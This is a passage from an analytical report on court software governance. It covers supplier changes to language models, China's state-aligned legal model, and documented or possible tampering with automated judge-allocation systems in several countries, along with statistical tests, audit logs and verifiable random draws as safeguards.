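Approval covers the product as it was when approved. Courts usually use commercial language models over the internet, so the supplier can replace the model or rewrite its standing instructions without changing what appears on the screen. A judge who repeats a request a month later may unknowingly be using different software.

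The EU Court's charter requires regular tests and audits of systems that the Court's own services or contractors develop. When the Court selects a third-party system, the charter requires only "all reasonable steps, based on available information" to check that it is fair and respects fundamental rights. Neither requirement covers a third-party product that changes after the Court selects it. CEPEJ's list of contract terms also does not mention notice of a new model version, although the guidelines call for regular audits and a defined way to roll back the most advanced uses.

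A court can ask for a version that the supplier may not change for an agreed period. The contract has to allow urgent security repairs and should require the supplier to keep the old version available, since a court can't return to a model that the company has switched off. An open-source model on the court's own server gives the court the most control over changes, because only the court can make them. The court may then have to use a weaker model, and it still depends on the developer's choice of training data.

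Retesting is the only way to find out whether a new version is worse. Suppose a court has 400 closed files for which trained assessors have listed what a correct summary must contain. It runs both versions on all of them. The old version fails on 16 files and the new one on 28. Both fail on ten of the same files, which don't help to compare the versions. Only the new version fails on another 18, and only the old version fails on another six.

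If the two versions were equally good, those 24 files would split roughly evenly, and a split at least as lopsided as 18 to 6 would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The court therefore has good reason to refuse the update. If it had tested each version on a different set of 400 files, the same numbers of failures would have fallen just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level. The test files also have to include unusual cases. Testing only files without annexes would have missed the fault in the update that made the appeals tool skip annexes.

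The court needs notice of a new version to do any of this. Thirty days would be enough to run the files and have assessors read the summaries that differ. With notice, the court can also avoid switching versions in the middle of a trial, and it knows which version to enter in its records.

Finally, if the court refuses an update and the supplier insists, the contract should let the court cancel without a penalty and take its data, templates and test files in a format that another product can read. For similar reasons, CEPEJ advises public bodies to minimise their dependence on particular products. An exit clause is little use to a court that cannot work for a month without the software, so the court also needs a second product or staff who can still do the job by hand.

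### China's political standards for court AI

In China, state influence over court AI is official policy. The Supreme People's Court introduced Faxin, its own language model for legal work, in November 2024. A division of the court's publishing house manages the project, according to Sprick's *AI for China's Courts*. Tsinghua University and Modelbest, a company with roots at the university, developed the model. Modelbest's investors include Huawei and the city governments of Beijing and Shenzhen.

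The training data came from four databases that China's highest court runs. One holds almost 160 million judgments, and another, which opened in 2024, contains cases selected and edited for publication. The court thus decides both which rulings the model is trained on and which ones count as examples.

The court's 2022 opinions on judicial AI require developers and users to follow the socialist core values at every stage. This official list of twelve values includes equality, justice and the rule of law as well as patriotism. A national standards committee, TC260, issued more specific requirements for generative AI in 2024. The risks it lists include harm to national unity or stability, but also discrimination, unfair competition and violations of privacy.

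Chinese universities have built tests to match. ShieldLM, from Tsinghua, uses almost 15,000 queries, some on politics and religion. LawBench, which measures legal skill, includes questions from the state judicial examination. In one, the model must pick which of four phrases does not belong to the socialist rule of law. The correct answer is "openness and fairness"; "serving the bigger picture" is one of the phrases that belong. The models tested on LawBench predicted court sentences well but were much worse at citing or applying the right article of law. Sprick found it unclear how the court had tested Faxin.

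The official justification is that judicial AI must not endanger public order, public morals or the public interest. Liu Zhiyuan, a developer at Tsinghua and Modelbest, argues that a legal model needs knowledge of law and society as well as values consistent with the core values. The publisher advertises authoritative content and a "correct political orientation". Defenders can add that every model absorbs values from somewhere, and that a published standard at least lets people see which values the state has chosen. The EU Court's charter ties the Court's own AI to "EU values", and European guidance also recommends that court tools rely on official legal sources, which helps prevent invented cases.

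Sprick answers that the model turns technology into a tool of political control over the courts. He expects the influence to be subtle. In a politically sensitive case, a judge may be glad to share responsibility with a machine designed to reflect political preferences. An official report he cites found that over 97% of Chinese courts used software that automatically sends judges similar cases, and that 91% used sentencing tools.

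The comparison with EU values is partly fair, but it fails when a citizen sues the state, because EU values include the rule of law, which requires courts that can rule against the government. A farmer who challenges the seizure of her land, for example, has to argue that officials acted unlawfully. If a model has learned to classify such arguments as a threat to stability, it may present her case less favourably before a judge has read it. Sprick describes no case in which the political standards changed a judgment, so their effect on results is plausible but unproven.

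### Money and security skills

The best argument for leaving court software to ministries and large suppliers is that they can pay for round-the-clock security staff, backup data centres and specialists whom a single court could not hire. According to the explanation of a bill before the Thüringer Landtag, the parliament of the German state of Thuringia, the courts' IT office finds it extremely difficult to hire technical staff because public pay there does not match the market. The bill would therefore let the office hand tasks to outside providers, under a law that protects judicial independence.

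Schleswig-Holstein's ministry had rejected a separate IT service for the courts in 2013 for similar reasons. The state was cutting staff and could not provide the posts the service needed, and it would have lost the savings from a shared provider. Judicial control does not guarantee security. Intruders have broken into the filing system that the US federal judiciary runs itself.

Ministry funding does not guarantee good software. France set aside €530 million and 260 extra posts for its justice IT plan for 2018 to 2022. Meneceur reports that in 2022 the national audit office criticised the ministry's priorities and budget monitoring and thought the plan mainly made up for past delays. In the early 1990s, French courts had been among the country's best-equipped public bodies because clerks and judges quickly built useful programs themselves. The ministry later centralised the main systems.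 Many programs from the 1990s and early 2000s still run critical processes, and they have maintenance and security problems.

The CCJE would let courts pay their IT specialists more to compete for staff, but parliament would have to fund this. Courts that cannot afford their own technicians can still keep the decisions that affect results. The ministry or company would run the servers, repair faults and defend against intruders, while elected judges with technical advice would have to approve any change to training data, defaults, rankings or model versions, except for urgent security repairs. This power to block changes goes beyond the monitoring in the German model. The cost need not be high. Schleswig-Holstein estimated that its commission's office would need at most half a full-time post, plus expenses and the members' time.

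## Tampering with automated case allocation

Judges have less room to correct the program that assigns cases than any other software that ministries and court administrations run. A judge can discard a bad draft produced by software, but she can't tell from the files on her desk whether the program assigned them fairly, and she never sees the files it assigned to other judges.

### Why the choice of judge matters

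A person who can choose which judge hears a case can change the outcome without influencing the judge. Suppose one judge allows 60% of appeals against a ministry and another allows 30%. If appeals are assigned between them at random, with equal chances, the ministry wins 55%. If the ministry can send every appeal to the second judge, it wins 70%, even though that judge decides each one honestly.

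Judges can differ widely in their decisions. Two Harris County magistrates, for example, agreed in only about 55% of similar bail cases. *Automated assignment of judges to court panels* (Büchel, Kiener and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that a judge's political affiliation can affect the outcome.

*Assessing randomness in case assignment* (Marcondes, Peixoto and Stern, 2018) compares the random allocation of court cases to the random assignment of treatments in a clinical trial. If patients could choose their treatment, the wealthy and well informed would more often get the one they wanted, and they would also be more likely to recover whatever treatment they received. Random assignment keeps a patient's advantages from influencing the treatment, and in court it keeps a litigant's money or connections from influencing which judge hears the case.

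### How a program picks a judge

The Swiss Federal Administrative Court, which has about 70 judges, has used allocation software since 2007. Büchel and colleagues explain it with an imaginary tax appeal in Italian. The software holds a profile of each judge, with languages, intended workload and, in some divisions, specialisms. Users can temporarily deactivate a judge. When the appeal arrives, someone enters its language and field of law and can give it a weight of up to 10 if it looks like a lot of work. The software removes the judges who do not handle tax cases in Italian. It then picks the three with the lowest workload accounts, which are running totals of the work each judge has received, and adds the new case to their accounts.

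This program draws lots only when two possible panels have the same total, which hardly ever happens, although some of the court's internal rules refer to "randomness". Balancing spreads the work evenly, but anyone who can see the accounts can work out who is next. Other courts draw lots among the eligible judges, often with a limit on how much their caseloads may differ.

| Step | What happens | How someone could steer the case |
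|---|---|---|
| Classification | An official enters the type of case | Picks a category that few judges handle |
| Eligible judges | The program compares the case with judges' profiles | Moves a judge into or out of a specialism |
| Exclusions | The program skips absent or disqualified judges | Marks other judges as absent |
| Workload | The program adds up past cases and their weights | Enters false weights so that a certain judge comes next |
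| Selection | The program draws lots or picks the least busy judge | Alters the code, or files the case when the right judge is due |
| Manual correction | An official replaces a judge | Gives a false reason, or none |

Only altering the code takes any technical skill. In the Dnipro case, the court employee allegedly just marked the other judges as unavailable.

### Manual changes in Switzerland

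Büchel and colleagues also measured how often the Swiss court followed its program. The court gave them the program's logs for January 2008 to December 2018, which covered 88,484 cases. They extracted the judges' names by computer from the front pages of almost 50,000 published judgments and matched 47,291 of these judgments to the logs. They could then compare the panel the program had formed with the one that decided the case.

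In 45% of the judgments, someone had assigned at least one panel member by hand. In 39%, someone had changed the panel after the first assignment. In 17%, the change was made in the court's separate case management system, so the allocation software recorded no reason for it and credited the work to the wrong judges.

Many reasons for choosing a judge manually are legitimate. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court accepts language, current workload, illness, a conflict of interest, the need for a timely judgment and the wish to keep related cases together. It seems to be stricter about changes to an existing panel, which need a reason that arose after the first assignment, such as a death, a long illness or maternity leave. Choosing a judge to get a particular result is never legitimate.

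Some Swiss practice falls between these two. Over the 11 years, 119 people used the software, including clerks and administrative staff. The Supreme Court lets a court delegate case allocation to clerks only if rigid criteria leave the clerks no discretion, and it is hard to see how picking a name from a drop-down menu meets that test. The unrecorded changes are also doubtful, because nobody can check them later.

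Much of the manual work probably had an innocent explanation. Most of the reasons users entered for later changes described things the software could have handled after simple adjustments. Only one department used the case weights, so in 97% of cases the program counted a huge appeal and a trivial one as equal work. Büchel and colleagues warn against calling manual changes manipulation, and their study did not identify any steered cases. But a steered case would have been easy to hide among the roughly 8,000 panels that someone changed outside the software.

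### Random draws and machine learning in China

Courts accept some manual choice partly because a random draw can send a difficult case to a beginner. Researchers can measure this drawback in China, because its provinces replaced manual allocation at different times and with different software. In the preliminary draft *Algorithm as Manager*, Zuo (2025) compares eight provinces that chose random allocation with 18 that chose machine-learning programs, which pick a judge based on results in past cases.

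Zuo used 66 million case documents to compare courts that had switched with courts that had not yet switched. After a switch to random allocation, experienced judges were no longer more likely to get complex cases. An index of court performance fell by 0.054 standard deviations, mainly because parties appealed more often. An index of judges' effort, based on features such as the length of judgments and the number of laws cited, fell by 0.114. Switching to allocation by machine learning did not significantly change either index.

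These are small losses, and many courts would accept them to stop litigants from choosing their judge. The result for machine learning does not mean that it is safer. Zuo thinks these programs largely copy the manual assignments they learned from. If a division head used to send a developer's cases to a friendly judge, the program could learn to do the same without anyone giving an order. This would be hard to discover because the companies keep the exact settings secret. Zuo did not measure favouritism under any of the three methods.

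### Bulgaria's Law Choice

Bulgarian courts used a program called Law Choice to assign cases to judges, and in 2014 it became a national scandal. In November the Supreme Judicial Council, which governs the courts, checked how the Sofia City Court had chosen a judge for the insolvency of Corporate Commercial Bank. BTA's *Check Finds Failure in Court Case Random Distribution System* reports that the council found failures in the system. The court said internet problems had prevented it from sending the record of the first selection, but the council found no evidence for this.

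In December the French ambassador publicly questioned how the same court had assigned a bankruptcy case involving subsidiaries of Belvedere, a drinks company. The country's largest association of judges then demanded new software from independent specialists, according to BTA's *Judges Association Wants Case Allocation Software Replaced Immediately*. The justice minister said the government might have a program built and donate it to the courts. BTA's *Justice Minister Criticizes SJC for New Case Assignment Software Public Procurement* reports that he called the council's decision to commission its own program disconcerting. His distrust was understandable, but a program from the government would have exposed the courts to government pressure.

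The Bulgarian Institute for Legal Initiatives inspected case allocation at the Sofia City Court and two supreme courts. *Unauthorized Intervention in the Random Case Assignment Software is Possible* reports that someone could tamper with the software. This finding is based on a small number of visits and does not show that anyone has done so.

The investigative site Bivol produced the strongest evidence, although it concerns jurors and not judges. One juror sat in 24 of 27 criminal cases heard by a deputy president of the Sofia City Court. Bivol put the odds of this at far less than one in a trillion trillion, and reports that an inquiry by the Supreme Judicial Council confirmed its findings. The exact odds depend on how many jurors were available. But even if this juror had a one in ten chance of selection each time, the odds of sitting in 24 or more of the 27 cases would be about one in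 460 quintillion, so the juror was not picked at random. The odds don't show who picked the juror, or whether the motive was to influence verdicts or just to work with someone who was always free.

Doubts continued after the new software was introduced. In 2021 the justice ministry found that courts and prosecutors followed different practices and sometimes went outside the rules, according to BTA's *Justice Ministry Finds Disparate Practice in Random Case Allocation* (2021). In January 2024 the Sofia City Court asked the EU Court of Justice how to deal with doubts about whether a criminal case had been randomly allocated, according to EUR-Lex's *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sofiyski gradski sad (Bulgaria)* (2024).

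### Poland's ministry-run draw

In Poland, the executive owns the system that allocates court cases. The Ministry of Justice tested its System for Random Allocation of Cases (SLPS) in three cities in 2017 and introduced it nationwide in 2018. The ministry promised a computer "blind like Themis", the Greek goddess of justice. When two civic groups, ePaństwo and Watchdog Polska, asked for details in 2017, the ministry released documents explaining how the system worked but refused to release the source code, according to the Eticas Foundation.

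Poland's Supreme Administrative Court later ruled that the algorithm could be public information. DELab UW's *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as Public Information* supports parts of the ruling but finds that it leaves the limits of the right of access unclear. The ministry now publishes a 44-page extract from its technical documents, the *Dokumentacja analityczna* (2025), which describes how the system randomly selects the reporting judge, who leads the case. Outsiders can use the extract to look for flaws in the design, but they cannot check whether the program on the ministry's servers follows that design.

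In October 2025 the justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, made the most serious allegation so far. 300Polityka's *Żurek* (2025) quotes him as saying that one person in the ministry could determine who got which case. He attributed this to IT specialists but cited no specific case. Judges had nicknamed the allocation system "ziobrolotek", a pun on a lottery and the name of an earlier minister, Zbigniew Ziobro. Żurek is a political opponent of Ziobro, so his word alone is weak evidence, though he was describing his own ministry's system.

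His deputy gave parliament a more detailed account a few weeks later. Mazur (2025) wrote that serious errors in the system's first year significantly affected allocation. He listed nine faults found since December 2023 and called none of them critical. Three days after one update, the ministry noticed that the system was leaving out absent judges when it divided up a colleague's cases, and the repair took another month. Another fault let users reduce a panel from three judges to one by following a particular sequence of steps. The contractor found it during testing, and the ministry knew of no court where it had happened.

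Errors are not manipulation, but a manipulator could have used a fault like the second. Mazur also announced a security audit that included the source code and was due to end on 10 January 2026. An audit of the current version could show whether one person can steer cases now, but it would be much weaker evidence about 2018 unless the ministry had kept the old code and logs.

Żurek meanwhile reduced the role of the draw. In cases with three judges, the system still draws the reporting judge, but a court president may have the other two chosen by open rules, such as an alphabetical list. On 12 November 2025 the Constitutional Tribunal held that the minister had exceeded his powers, because a statute requires the draw (*The Minister of Justice's Regulation amending the Regulation on the Rules*, 2025). The government disputes the Tribunal's composition and has kept the change. *Reforma w toku*,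 the government's mid-2026 review, reports faster proceedings in large courts and almost no complaints.

The lack of complaints is poor evidence, since parties rarely learn how their panel was chosen. Unlike the draw, an alphabetical list is easy to check afterwards, but it is also easy to predict, and the two judges chosen from it can outvote the one chosen by the draw.

The EU Court of Justice ruled on SLPS, Poland's random case allocation system, on 15 October 2026. In Warsaw, the court's governing body had released a judge from cases already assigned to her, and SLPS had drawn a replacement. EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* describes the issue as a machine that belongs to the executive and nobody may look inside. Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026) reports that the Court nevertheless accepted the new panel as an independent tribunal established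 by law, but added that the system should follow transparent rules that exclude arbitrary use and unauthorised interference. Ministry ownership alone therefore does not invalidate a Polish panel, and a party who suspects tampering needs evidence of it.

### Hungary's published logs

Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, publishes its case allocation logs every week. A law that took effect in June 2023, as part of the country's plan for EU recovery money, tightened the court's allocation rules. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, compared the rules with the logs soon afterwards and concluded that a court leader could still choose the judges in an individual case.

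The Kúria's allocation scheme assigns each case to a chamber of five or six judges, but many cases need only three. If any three members could sit, a chamber of six would offer 20 possible panels. The general rule narrows this by requiring two presiding judges and a reporting judge, but it allows exceptions. The logs record the chamber but not the names of the judges who will decide the case. They also omit the hour and minute of arrival, although the order of arrival determines the case number.

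In complex civil cases, the presiding judge may also enlarge the panel from three judges to five, and the committee found no rule that prevents this once work on the case has begun. A presiding judge who is losing two to one could add two colleagues who agree with him and win three to two. This would not show in the logs, which record neither the legal basis for the panel's size nor the reason for departing from the main rule.

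In July 2023 the committee asked the Kúria for the software's source code, specification and development contract, or for data proving that the program allocates cases without human intervention. The Kúria extended its deadline for answering to 4 August. The code would settle only part of the dispute, because most of the choices the committee criticises are made before or after the program runs. In its analysis, the committee identifies opportunities for tampering but does not accuse anyone of having used them.

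### Georgia's predictable draw

Georgia introduced random case allocation in all its courts on 31 December 2017, mainly to stop court presidents from choosing which judge heard a case. Georgian Democracy Initiative's *Legal and Technical Analysis of the New System of Case Distribution* found that presidents still had much of that power. In Tbilisi, the court president decided which judges belonged to each narrow specialism, and the program selected only from those judges. Presidents also chose the other members of some panels and drew up the duty rosters for urgent cases.

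The High Council of Justice, which runs the courts, rejected these concerns in an annex to the same analysis. It said that specialisms rarely change and that presidents fix the rosters long before anyone files a case. Fixing the rosters early gives less protection than the Council suggests, because an investigator who wants a search warrant can often wait until a particular judge is on duty.

Georgia's rule for balancing caseloads can also be used to tamper with allocation. The caseloads of judges in the same group may differ by at most three cases, so when the gap reaches three, the program leaves out the judge with the most cases until the gap narrows. If two judges in a group of three have 25 cases each and the third has 22, the program leaves out the first two, and the next case must go to the third. A court president who can see the totals can steer a case to that judge by telling the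 registry when to enter it.

The Georgian Democracy Initiative proposed that courts collect new cases, shuffle them and assign them together two or three times a day. The council replied that assignments in a batch would be even easier to predict. That would be true if the cases stayed in order. After a shuffle, a court president might still know which judges will receive cases, but not which of them will get a particular case.

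The software was poorly protected. Its developers wrote no technical specification before building it, and they used Microsoft's standard random-number function, which is less secure than the equipment casinos use, according to the analysis. They updated the program almost every week, and it was unclear who had to approve the updates. A technician could in theory create a user account, use it to send chosen cases to one judge, and then delete it, though the analysis reports no instance of this.

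| Country | Established | Suspected or possible |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | Failures in the allocation of a bank's insolvency; one juror in 24 of 27 cases | That someone steered cases to chosen judges |
| Poland | Serious errors in the first year; smaller faults since | That one person in the ministry could choose the judge |
| Hungary | Logs that omit the final panel and the reasons for exceptions | That court leaders use their discretion to influence results |
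| Georgia | Presidents' powers over specialisms, panels and rosters; an unsealed program | That presidents or technicians steer cases |

### Testing the results for bias

Outsiders can still examine the results without the code. Suppose a court assigns 200 cases by lot among ten equally eligible judges. Each judge should get about 200 × 0.1 = 20. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical chance variation around 20, is √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 4.2. A judge who receives 35 cases is therefore about 3.5 standard deviations above the expected number. A particular judge would receive 35 or more by chance only about once in 1,300 sets of 200 cases.

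That figure applies to a judge whom the investigator picked before looking at the data. If she instead checks all ten judges and reports the highest count, the odds rise to about one in 130, because any of the ten could have a high count by chance. This is still good evidence. But if she searches 40 courts of the same size, she has a better than one in four chance of finding a judge with 35 cases even if every draw was fair.

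The problem is worse with smaller deviations. A given judge gets 29 or more cases by chance only about 3% of the time, which may look suspicious, but in a court with ten judges, at least one will reach 29 in about one period out of four. A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold for suspicion by the number of judges tested, so a judge's result counts as suspicious only if its probability is below 0.5% rather than 5%. A total of 35 cases is still suspicious under this stricter threshold, but 29 is not.

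Marcondes and colleagues ran a more elaborate test on Brazil's Supreme Federal Court, which used secret software to assign cases. Their data covered 625,498 cases of 14 types between February 2008 and July 2017. The raw totals varied widely among the court's 11 seats. In one type of appeal, one seat received 37,605 cases and another 9,569. But seats sometimes stood empty, the court's president takes no part in the ordinary draw, and the court said it gave fewer new cases to seats that had already received many.

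The researchers built a model that allowed for the vacancies and for each seat's past share. With a Bonferroni correction, they still found unequal chances in 13 of the 14 types. Most of the differences were small, but with this much data even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. For the appeal type above, a seat that received 2% more than an equal share would be three standard deviations above that share.

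In a few case types, some seats were clearly more likely to be drawn than others. The cause may be innocent, because the court sends related cases to the judge who already has the first one, and the data did not identify these cases. Marcondes and colleagues therefore did not conclude that the draw was biased. The court could have resolved the question by marking related cases in its data.

Small courts can have too few judges and cases for the standard test of random assignment. *Judicial Favoritism of Politicians* (2020) studied small claims courts in São Paulo with an average of 1.74 judges per court and ten relevant cases per judge. It therefore examined the kind of case each judge received instead of the number. If assignment is random, knowing the judge should not help to predict a fact such as the politician's age. The results, obtained with a method suited to small numbers, were consistent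 with random assignment.

Looking at the kind of case also works better than counting cases when the program balances workloads. If someone steers a case to a judge, the program adds it to her total and sends the next ones to her colleagues. At the end of the year, every judge has 20 cases, so the totals don't show the steering. But suppose 12 of the 200 cases involve the finance ministry and six of those went to one judge. She should have received about one, and she would get six or more by chance only about once in 1,850 years. Again, the investigator has to choose the ministry before seeing the data, because among enough categories one will always look odd.

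None of these tests can reveal a single steered case. One extra case raises a judge's count from 20 to 21, a change of less than a quarter of a standard deviation, and someone who wants to win one important lawsuit needs to steer only that case. Marcondes and colleagues point out that past statistics cannot establish whether any individual case went through a proper draw. To establish that, a court needs a trustworthy record of the draw itself.

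## Recording, limiting and verifying changes to an algorithm

A trustworthy record of a draw has to include the corrections officials make to it. The two rules on court software conflict when officials make these corrections. Officials must be able to mark a sick judge as absent, replace a judge who knows one of the parties, or withdraw a faulty update, but nobody may use those powers to steer a case. The court employee in Dnipro, for example, allegedly steered a debt claim with a function that every court needs when a judge falls ill.

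It is better for a court to keep the override button, limit who can use it, and show each use to someone without that power. If the court removed the button, the program would assign cases to judges who are in hospital, and no official could stop it.

### Permissions

A permission is a technical limit on what an account can do. Permissions separate lawful correction from tampering only if they match legal authority and nobody can both make a change and approve it, a rule security specialists call separation of duties. A court could divide the work as follows.

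| Role | Use | Override | Configure | Change the program or model | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Search, summary and drafting tools | Any advice in her own cases | No | No | Sees the record of her own use |
| Registry clerk | Enters case details | No, but can report an error | No | No | No |
| Court president | Sees who received each case | Proposes a reassignment on legal grounds | Proposes absences, specialisms and case weights | No | Reads the allocation log |
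| Second approver, such as an elected judge | No | Confirms or refuses the reassignment | Confirms or refuses the setting | Confirms or refuses a new version | Reads the allocation log |
| Technician or supplier | Test cases only | No | No | Prepares a new version and installs it after approval | Reads fault reports |
| Outside auditor | No | No | No | No | Reads all system logs and changes nothing |

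Under this division, a court president who wants a particular judge to hear a case can't get a technician to adjust the workload figures, because the technician's account has no access to them. She has to propose the change under her own name, and a second person has to agree.

The official must enter a reason that an auditor can check. An auditor can compare "on leave 3 to 7 March, request 52" with the leave register, but "organisational needs" could describe any change. In Dnipro, a second official with that register would have seen that the judges recorded as absent were at work. The changes made to Swiss panels outside the allocation software had no recorded reason.

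This is consistent with CEPEJ's rule that judges need not explain why they rejected a tool's suggestion, because the parties still get reasons in the judgment. Nobody publishes the reasons for marking a judge as absent, so the log may be the only record of them.

Two-person approval can be too slow when, for example, a judge calls in sick an hour before an urgent detention hearing. In such cases, the program could let one official act alone, flag the change, and require confirmation by the next working day. The rule also fails if the second person works for the first, shares her password, or approves requests without checking them. A small court could use an approver from a neighbouring court.

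### Chained logs

Permissions do not stop an intruder or the administrator who sets them, and either can try to erase the evidence. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes log rewriting as a common feature of break-ins. A chained log makes the rewriting detectable but does not prevent it.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. Science News' *There's no cheating this random number generator* compares the hash to a fingerprint. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

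In a chained log, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. The hashes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Event | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02, clerk 14 marks Judges Berg and Holm as absent | 0000 | a41f |
| 2 | 09:04, program assigns case 481 to Judge Lund | a41f | 7c20 |
| 3 | 09:10, clerk 14 marks Judges Berg and Holm as present | 7c20 | e95b |

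Suppose clerk 14 later changes the first entry so that it names clerk 9. The hash of that entry becomes, say, 03d8, but entry 2 still contains the old hash, a41f. If he corrects entry 2, its own hash changes, and entry 3 no longer matches it. To hide the change, he has to rewrite every later entry in the log.

A computer can do that in moments. The forged chain will be consistent, and the only sign of the change will be that it no longer ends in e95b. Someone can notice this only if they hold a copy of e95b that the clerk and the court's administrators cannot change. The court could send each new hash to another court or the bar association without revealing anything about the cases. Kroll and colleagues suggest publishing such values in a newspaper or official gazette. A court administration could also print them in a report on case allocation, such as the Agency for Digitalisation in Justice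 and Court Administration's *Raport privind repartizarea automatizată aleatorie a dosarelor în instanțele de judecată* (2026), which covers Moldova's courts in May 2026.

Bulgaria's Law Choice program shows why the outside copy matters more than the chain. *Distributed Random Number Generation for the Needs of Public Governance* (Lalev, 2018) describes how a user with no special skill could cheat it. The user could back up the program's data files and run the draw. If the wrong judge came up, the user could restore the backup, which erased all trace of the draw, and try again. With ten judges, getting the judge the user wanted would take ten attempts on average. A chained log on the same computer would not have helped, because the restored backup would contain an older chain in which every hash was correct. An outside body that had received the hash of the discarded draw would have noticed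 that the draw was missing.

Bulgaria responded by centralising the draw and making the files harder to delete. Lalev considers this inadequate because whoever administers the central computer can still manipulate it.

Outside copies also have limits. If the court sends a hash once a day, an intruder has up to a day to rewrite the newest entries, so the court should send one after every draw. A hash can prove that someone altered the log, but the court needs a full backup under separate control to restore the original text. A hash chain also preserves entries that were false when they were made. If a clerk records a holiday that never happened, the false entry will stay in the log with the clerk's name beside it.

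### A draw that outsiders can check

Even an honest log shows only which judge the program picked. Kroll and colleagues worked out how an authority can prove that a random choice was fair, and applied the method to the lottery for American immigrant visas. Adapted to a court with seven eligible judges, numbered 0 to 6, it would work like this:

1. Before the case arrives, the court picks a long secret number at random. It publishes the hash of that number and the list of eligible judges.
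2. The claimant files the case, and the registry gives it the next case number.
3. At a time the rules fix in advance, such as two minutes after filing, an independent service publishes a random value.
4. The court's program joins the secret number, the public value and the case number, and calculates the hash of all three. A hash can be read as a number. In this toy example it is 1,000,003. Seven goes into that 142,857 times, which makes 999,999, and leaves a remainder of 4. Judge 4 gets the case.
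5. The court reveals its secret number. Anyone can check that it matches the hash from step 1 and repeat the calculation.

The court cannot choose a secret that favours judge 4, because it must commit to the secret before it knows the public value. The service that publishes the value can't favour anyone either, because it doesn't know the secret. Using the case number in the calculation gives separate results to two cases filed in the same minute. Step 5 reveals the secret, so the court needs a new one for the next draw. Alternatively, it could use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the court did the calculation correctly without revealing the secret.

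Taking a remainder can favour some judges if the hash has few possible values. If the hash could only be a number from 0 to 9, judges 0, 1 and 2 would each come up for two of the ten values and the other four judges for one each. A common type of hash has about 77 digits, which makes the difference far too small to matter.

Several services, called randomness beacons, publish random values. One at the University of Chile publishes a value every minute. *Random UChile*, by Gómez, Hevia and Ortiz, reports that it mixes the output of its own hardware with data on the latest Chilean earthquake, a few seconds of live university radio and the newest block of a cryptocurrency. *Why Me?*, an earlier article on the same project, explains that the beacon adds each value to a signed hash chain so that nobody can replace an old one without being noticed. The US standards institute NIST runs another beacon.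 Kroll and colleagues report some distrust of it because the National Security Agency had very likely put a back door into a random-number method that NIST standardised. A court that mixes values from two or three beacons does not have to trust any one of them.

### What the draw does not prove

The eligibility list is the weakest point. Judge 4 has a one in seven chance of being drawn if the list is accurate. If someone falsely removes four colleagues, that chance rises to one in three, and every check in step 5 still succeeds. Courts remove judges who are on leave from the list before each draw, as a Ukrainian court's published allocation rules require, and cryptography can't establish whether a judge is on leave. But if the court publishes the list before the draw, a judge who is at work can see that she has been wrongly left off.

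Once a dishonest court knows the public value, it could also work out the result for every waiting case number and give the convenient number to the case it cares about. The registry therefore has to fix each case's number on arrival. Bulgaria's instruction on case allocation software already requires courts to allocate cases in order of arrival. A court that dislikes the result could also claim to have lost its secret and ask for a new draw. To prevent this, it could deposit a sealed copy of the secret with another body beforehand.

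Many cases are assigned to a judge without a draw. Softplan's *Distribuição Processual*, a help page for software that Brazilian courts use, lists three routes for first-instance cases: a link to an earlier case, a direct assignment, or a weighted draw. Someone who wants a certain judge could invent a link to one of that judge's existing cases. The log should therefore record which route each case took, who chose it and why.

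### Letting the parties take part

In another design, the parties produce the random number themselves. *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems* (Silva, Simplicio and colleagues, 2020) proposes that people with opposing interests, such as the prosecutor and the defence lawyer, each pick a number and publish a hash of it. They reveal the numbers only after all the hashes are published. If the prosecutor picked 5, the defence 3 and the bar council 1, the sum is 9. With seven judges, dividing 9 by 7 leaves a remainder of 2, so judge 2 gets the case.

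Because there are only seven possible numbers, an opponent could hash them all and see which hash matched. Each participant therefore adds a long random value to the number before hashing it. The result is fair as long as one participant picks at random, even if all the others conspire. To give judges unequal chances, the list can include a full-time judge twice and a half-time judge once.

If all the participants conspire, they can rig the draw and it will still look fair, so Silva and colleagues want opposing parties to take part. The last person to reveal a number can also cheat alone, because they already know the outcome and can refuse to reveal their number if they dislike it. Silva and colleagues suggest that the others could then start again without that person, but this gives the cheat a second chance, raising the odds of getting judge 4, for example, from 14% to about 27%. Lalev's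 design for Bulgaria, in which outside guarantors take part in each draw, assumes that some authority can force everyone to finish. A court could do this by imposing a fine, or by having the bar council replace a lawyer who refuses.

Courts have been slow to adopt any of these methods. Silva and colleagues published working code and were building a prototype mobile application. *Randomization and Fair Judgment in Law and Science* (2020) offered Brazilian courts another free tool, in the hope that they would soon use it. The Chilean team considered a pilot for choosing who decides disputes over ".cl" internet addresses, but the three public projects that Gómez and colleagues later listed concerned audits of public employees, the selection of poll workers and a citizens' assembly. None of these works reports a court that assigns its cases this way.

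One reason may be that a court gains little from it directly, since an honest court already knows that its draw is fair and a dishonest one does not want its draw checked. Litigants benefit, but they rarely have a say in which software the court buys.

### Whether to publish the source code

The simpler and more common demand is for courts to publish the program's source code. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court refused requests for the code of its allocation system, partly under the industrial secrets exception in the law on access to information. Silva and colleagues reply that making a system's safety depend on a secret design is poor practice, and that security specialists have thought so for more than a century. They also worry that suspicion about the draw that allocates cases spreads to the judgments, because the court decides some of the country's most divisive questions.

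Courts have reason to be cautious about publishing code. An intruder can use it to find weak points, and a court with two technicians may need weeks to repair one. Litigants could also use it to predict the draw. Kroll and colleagues accept that some programs, such as those that choose which tax returns to audit, need secrecy for this reason.

Neither argument for keeping the code secret is strong in case allocation. Insiders already know how the program behaves, and the Ukrainian and Bulgarian methods of cheating required no knowledge of the code. Secrecy mostly hides flaws from outsiders who might report them. If publishing the code makes the next judge predictable, the allocation rule is at fault, and lawyers who file often will work out the pattern anyway. A draw that depends on a future public value stays unpredictable even when everyone can read the program. The court must keep its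 passwords and current secret number confidential, but these are not part of the code.

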